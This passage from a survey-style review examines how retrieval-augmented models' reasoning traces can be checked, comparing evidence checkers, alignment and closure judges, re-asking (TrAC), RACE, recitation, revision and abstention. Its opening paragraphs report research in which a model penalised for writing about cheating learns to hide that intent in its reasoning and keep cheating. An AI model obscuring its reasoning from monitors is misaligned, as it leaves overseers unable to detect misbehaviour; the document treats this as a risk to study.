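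Penalties on written reasoning carry the same risk. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a model under strong pressure not to write about cheating could learn to hide its intent and keep cheating. They recommend against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

The same thing could happen with retrieved passages, though those experiments didn't test them. If developers penalised a search agent for writing that it remembered an answer, it might leave that out and still answer from memory. Its score for faithful reasoning would go up, and anyone checking the trace would lose a useful warning.

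CIPO is less exposed to this problem because it measures the effect of hiding a passage, not what the model writes in its thoughts. But a model could still raise its score by copying sentences from the passages into its thoughts, even if the copied sentences don't affect the answer.

A safer check is to change the passage after training and see whether the answer changes. EchoSpec's gains look smaller on that test. When Yang and colleagues edited the source passage, their Qwen2.5-7B agent, trained to seek out evidence, gave the new answer to 13.5% and 16.9% of questions in the two test sets. Search-R1, with its exact-match reward, did slightly better on both. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to their agent abstaining when an edited passage contradicted its memorized knowledge.

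## Whether the errors can be caught when the answer is given

Better training won't remove every error, so a system may also need to check each answer before the user sees it. There is no reference answer at that point, so the check can use only the question, the passages, the reasoning trace, the submitted answer, and anything the model produces when prompted again.

Different checks test different links:

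| Check | Link it tests | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Question to passages | The question with the information in the passages |
| Evidence support | Passages to trace | Each claim in the response with the passages |
| Question alignment | Question to trace | What the question asks with what the trace pursues |
| Closure | Trace to answer | The submitted answer with what the trace establishes |
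| Asking again | Trace to answer | The submitted answer with a new one drawn from the same trace |
| Repeated attempts | No single link | Several traces and answers to the same question |

### Checking claims against the passages

An evidence-support checker splits a response into separate claims, usually with a language model, and decides whether the passages support each one. The score is the share of claims that the passages support. Suppose a model answers the invented question about the Varnholm Library by writing that Marta Lindqvist designed it and died in Bergen. The passages support the first claim but not the second, since Bergen is where the builder died, so the score is 0.5.

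A trace that establishes only that Lindqvist designed the library and worked in Oslo would get a perfect score, even if the model then answered "Oslo".

Chu and colleagues measured how much this matters by running three evidence checkers on their 2,598 labelled responses. RAGAS and VeriScore work roughly as described above, and both used GPT-5.6 Luna. AlignScore uses a much smaller model to score each step against each passage, then averages the steps' best scores.

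The team also tested two judges that are not given the passages. The alignment judge, again GPT-5.6 Luna, gets only the question and the trace and estimates the probability that the trace addresses the question. The closure judge, an older model trained to predict whether one text implies another, predicts whether the submitted answer follows from the trace.

All five methods produce scores, so someone has to choose the score below which the software flags a response. Chu and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the reliable traces, those that were both locally sound and globally sufficient. At these thresholds, the evidence checkers caught up to 40.8% of the traces with an unsupported step, but at most 11.0% of the cases in the local-global gap. The alignment judge caught 66.7% of the path deviations in the gap, and the closure judge caught 56.5% of the decoupled answers.

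Applied to 1,000 responses with the same mix of faults, these rates give the following approximate counts:

| Checker | Unsupported step (207) | Path deviation (20) | Incomplete reasoning (10) | Decoupled answer (27) | False alarms (737 reliable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 85 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Up to 37 |
| VeriScore | 82 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Up to 37 |
| AlignScore | 23 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Up to 37 |
| Alignment judge | 107 | 13 | 6 | 5 | Up to 37 |
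| Closure judge | 28 | 3 | 6 | 15 | Up to 37 |

RAGAS would catch about 91 of the 263 faulty traces. It would miss the rest partly because it averages over steps, so a trace with one unsupported step in five still scores 0.8. Raising the threshold to 1 would flag some reliable traces too, since they averaged only 0.92, presumably because the checker rejects some claims that the passages support.

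Flagging a response when either the alignment judge or the closure judge rejects it would catch 34 to 45 of the about 56 gap cases, depending on how much the two judges' catches overlap. It would also produce 37 to 74 false alarms.

The alignment judge also caught more traces with unsupported steps than any evidence checker did, even though it didn't see the evidence. About a quarter of the traces with unsupported steps also pursued the wrong target, but this overlap explains at most half of the ones it caught. The judge may also flag traces that end by claiming the passages lack the answer, although the human annotators could count such traces as aligned.

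A response flagged for a faulty trace can still have the right answer. Among 1,000 responses, about 186 would have wrong answers, all with faulty traces, and another 77 would have right answers despite faulty traces. A system that blocked every response with a faulty trace would therefore also withhold those 77 right answers.

The thresholds worked fairly well on questions the team hadn't used to set them, with false-alarm rates of 4.5–5.1%. But setting a threshold requires responses that people have already labelled, and a company with different documents would probably need to label its own.

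### Asking for the answer again

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, use the model that wrote a trace to test the link from that trace to the answer. They add the words "The final answer is" to the finished trace and let the model complete the sentence in at most 16 tokens.

In the paper's example, a model solves 3(x − 2) = 24. It correctly works out in its trace that x − 2 = 8 and x = 10, but submits 8. When asked again after the trace, it answers 10, and the mismatch between the two answers exposes the error. The same method should catch a model that concludes in its trace that Lindqvist died in Gothenburg and then submits "Bergen".

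TrAC records whether the two answers match, how probable the new answer's tokens were, and how the model's uncertainty rose and fell during the original response. A simple statistical model, trained on responses marked right or wrong, combines these measurements into one score.

On five sets of maths problems, the two answers matched for 87.6% of the right responses and 24.7% of the wrong ones. A mismatch doesn't mean the trace was right, though, because a muddled trace can produce two different wrong answers.

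Researchers usually measure such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. TrAC averaged 0.894 across six models. The usual alternative, which has the model answer eight times and counts how many answers agree, averaged 0.878. In timing tests on one model, TrAC added 2% to the response time, while answering eight times added 139%.

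Asking again also helps when all eight answers agree and a vote therefore gives every response the same confidence. This happened for 7,485 responses, 243 of which were wrong. The measurements from asking again separated the right responses from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.839.

These results may not carry over to questions about passages. On a handful of tests outside maths, asking again averaged 0.685, compared with 0.791 for voting. A version trained on maths transferred poorly. None of the tests supplied retrieved passages. The method also needs token probabilities and a way to continue the model's own trace, which some commercial services don't provide.

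It has a blind spot too. If the trace treats the builder as the architect, the model will probably answer "Bergen" both times.

If a model's answer doesn't match its trace, reviewing the answer is better than replacing it automatically. Accuracy fell when Li, Krishnan and Padman had a model rewrite its answers to match its traces after repeated user objections.

### Comparing several attempts

Counting matching answers does not check how the model reached them. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answers a HotpotQA question four times. Three of the answers mention New York City, but their reasoning traces differ and contain invented claims.

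Their method, RACE, generates five extra responses and uses a small model to condense each trace to its main steps. It then adds up four signs of trouble:

- The steps in the main trace contradict the other traces.
- The answers differ in meaning.
- The main trace makes the other attempts' answers hard to predict.
- The full trace mentions many people, places and things that the condensed version leaves out, which suggests speculation.

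Wang and colleagues tested six reasoning models on HotpotQA without any passages. RACE's AUROC ranged from 0.767 to 0.810, which was 0.01 to 0.04 above the best competing method for each model. The models got a passage for only one of the four datasets, SQuAD. RACE scored highest on SQuAD for five of the six models, but for QwQ-32B a method that used only the answers scored 0.803 to RACE's 0.774.

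RACE relies more on comparing a model's reasoning traces with each other than on comparing the reasoning with the answer. On HotpotQA, removing the comparison between traces lowered the AUROC by 0.020 to 0.033, while removing the comparison with the answer lowered it by at most 0.007. So RACE mostly detects that a model reasons differently each time, and it can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently.

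In a timing test, RACE took 49% longer than generating a single response. Most of the added time went to generating the extra responses, even though the software produced them in parallel.

### Reciting the evidence and splitting the question

Other methods try to prevent the error by changing how the model arrives at its answer. Du and colleagues found that long inputs harm reasoning even when a model can recite the facts. They propose that the model first copy out the relevant evidence, and that the software then start a new prompt containing only that evidence and the question.

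This method raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on school maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7% when the input included about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant essays. It also added 5.6 points when there were no essays, so some of the gain was unrelated to length.

GPT-4o gained much less. On two question-answering tasks from RULER, a test of long inputs, it gained 0 to 2.6 points and 2.0 to 4.0 points, respectively. The largest gain, from 68.4% to 72.4%, came at 32,000 tokens.

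The method requires an extra call to the model, and it fails if the recitation is incomplete. If the model copies out the passage naming Lindqvist as the architect but leaves out her biography, it can't get the right city from the new prompt. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the open models, because failures to recite the evidence lowered those models' scores.

Answering sub-questions separately, as the InfoQA system of Wan, Gao and colleagues does, also keeps each prompt short. Each short answer is easier to check against a passage than a whole reasoning trace is. But the system has to check each answer before using it in the next question, or an early mistake will lead to errors in later ones.

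### When revision does harm

A system can also draft an answer and then revise it using the passages. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues measured accuracy before and after revision on 25,870 factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B drafted each answer from memory and got 47.4% right. Revising every draft raised accuracy to between 53.7% and 57.8%, depending on the search method.

Revision fixed 18–26% of the wrong drafts but spoiled 6–7% of the right ones. In one case, the model had correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned a later wife, Anne of Cleves, and the model switched to her. The best search method fixed the most drafts but spoiled about as many as the other methods did.

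The researchers trained a model to predict, from the question, draft and passages, whether a revision would help. Revising only the drafts it selected was 1.1 to 1.3 points more accurate than revising every draft. The model allowed 94–96% of the helpful revisions, but also 38–46% of the harmful ones. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers hid the passages from the model or replaced them with another question's, so the prediction depended largely on the passages.

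In a simpler alternative, a trained selector decided whether to keep the draft or replace it with a fresh answer, which the model then wrote from the passages without seeing the draft. This scored about two points higher than choosing between the draft and its revision for Llama, and at least four points higher for OLMo 3 7B. Llama's fresh answers were less accurate overall than its revisions, but they were right on more of the questions where the draft was wrong. Offering the revision as a third choice brought no significant improvement.

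These figures rely on a model judge, and the benefit of revision is less certain in the sample that a person graded. In that sample, revision corrected 8.5% of all answers and made 5.7% wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study also left out multi-hop questions, where a revision could introduce an error at any step of the reasoning.

### Declining to answer

When no repair looks safe, the system can decline to answer. Models are poor at deciding when to decline once they have passages. In tests by Joren and colleagues, adding passages reduced the share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined from 84.1% to 52%, and the share that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined from 100% to 18.6%.

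Declining whenever the passages lack sufficient context would throw away many right answers, because the models often answered such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. For commercial models, they ask for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sample 20 answers and have the model rate whether they are correct.

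A simple statistical model uses the label and the confidence to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the system declines to answer if the predicted risk of error is too high. The developer can set a strict limit for medical questions and a looser one for casual use.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead declines 30 of them, including 22 it would have gotten wrong, it gets 52 of the other 70 right. Accuracy on the answered questions rises from 60% to 74%, but users lose eight right answers.

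Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on answered questions by up to 2–10% over using confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 on HotpotQA when it answered only the safest questions, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. The label made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma got so few of those questions right that its confidence already captured most of what could be predicted.

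How they computed the label may also have hurt results on multi-hop questions. To save computation, they used a smaller rater that read the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and labeled the context sufficient if any one chunk was. If one chunk names the architect and another gives her place of death, neither is sufficient alone, so the context would be labeled insufficient even though the two chunks together answer the question.

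All these gains were measured on 2024 models, and newer ones may judge their own confidence better or worse. Training models to decline was less successful. Models fine-tuned on examples with "I don't know" as the answer still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

### Errors that pass every check

Suppose the passage about Lindqvist wrongly gives Malmö as her place of death. A model that reads it correctly will answer "Malmö". The passages support every claim, the trace addresses the right question, and the answer follows from it. Asking again gives the same answer, as do five more attempts. The context also counts as sufficient, because the definition of sufficient context doesn't require the information to be true.

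Outdated pages cause the same problem in practice. When GPT-5.6 Luna named PayPal's former chief executive as the current one, it cited an old article on PayPal's own website. An evidence checker given that article could approve the answer. To catch the error, a system would have to compare the article's date with the date of the question or look for a newer source.

A checker can also make the same mistake as the model. If both misread a table or treat two people with the same name as one, the checker will approve the error. Chu and colleagues used checkers from different model families than the models they tested, to reduce bias towards models from the checker's own family. That may also reduce shared mistakes, but models from different companies can still misread the same passage.
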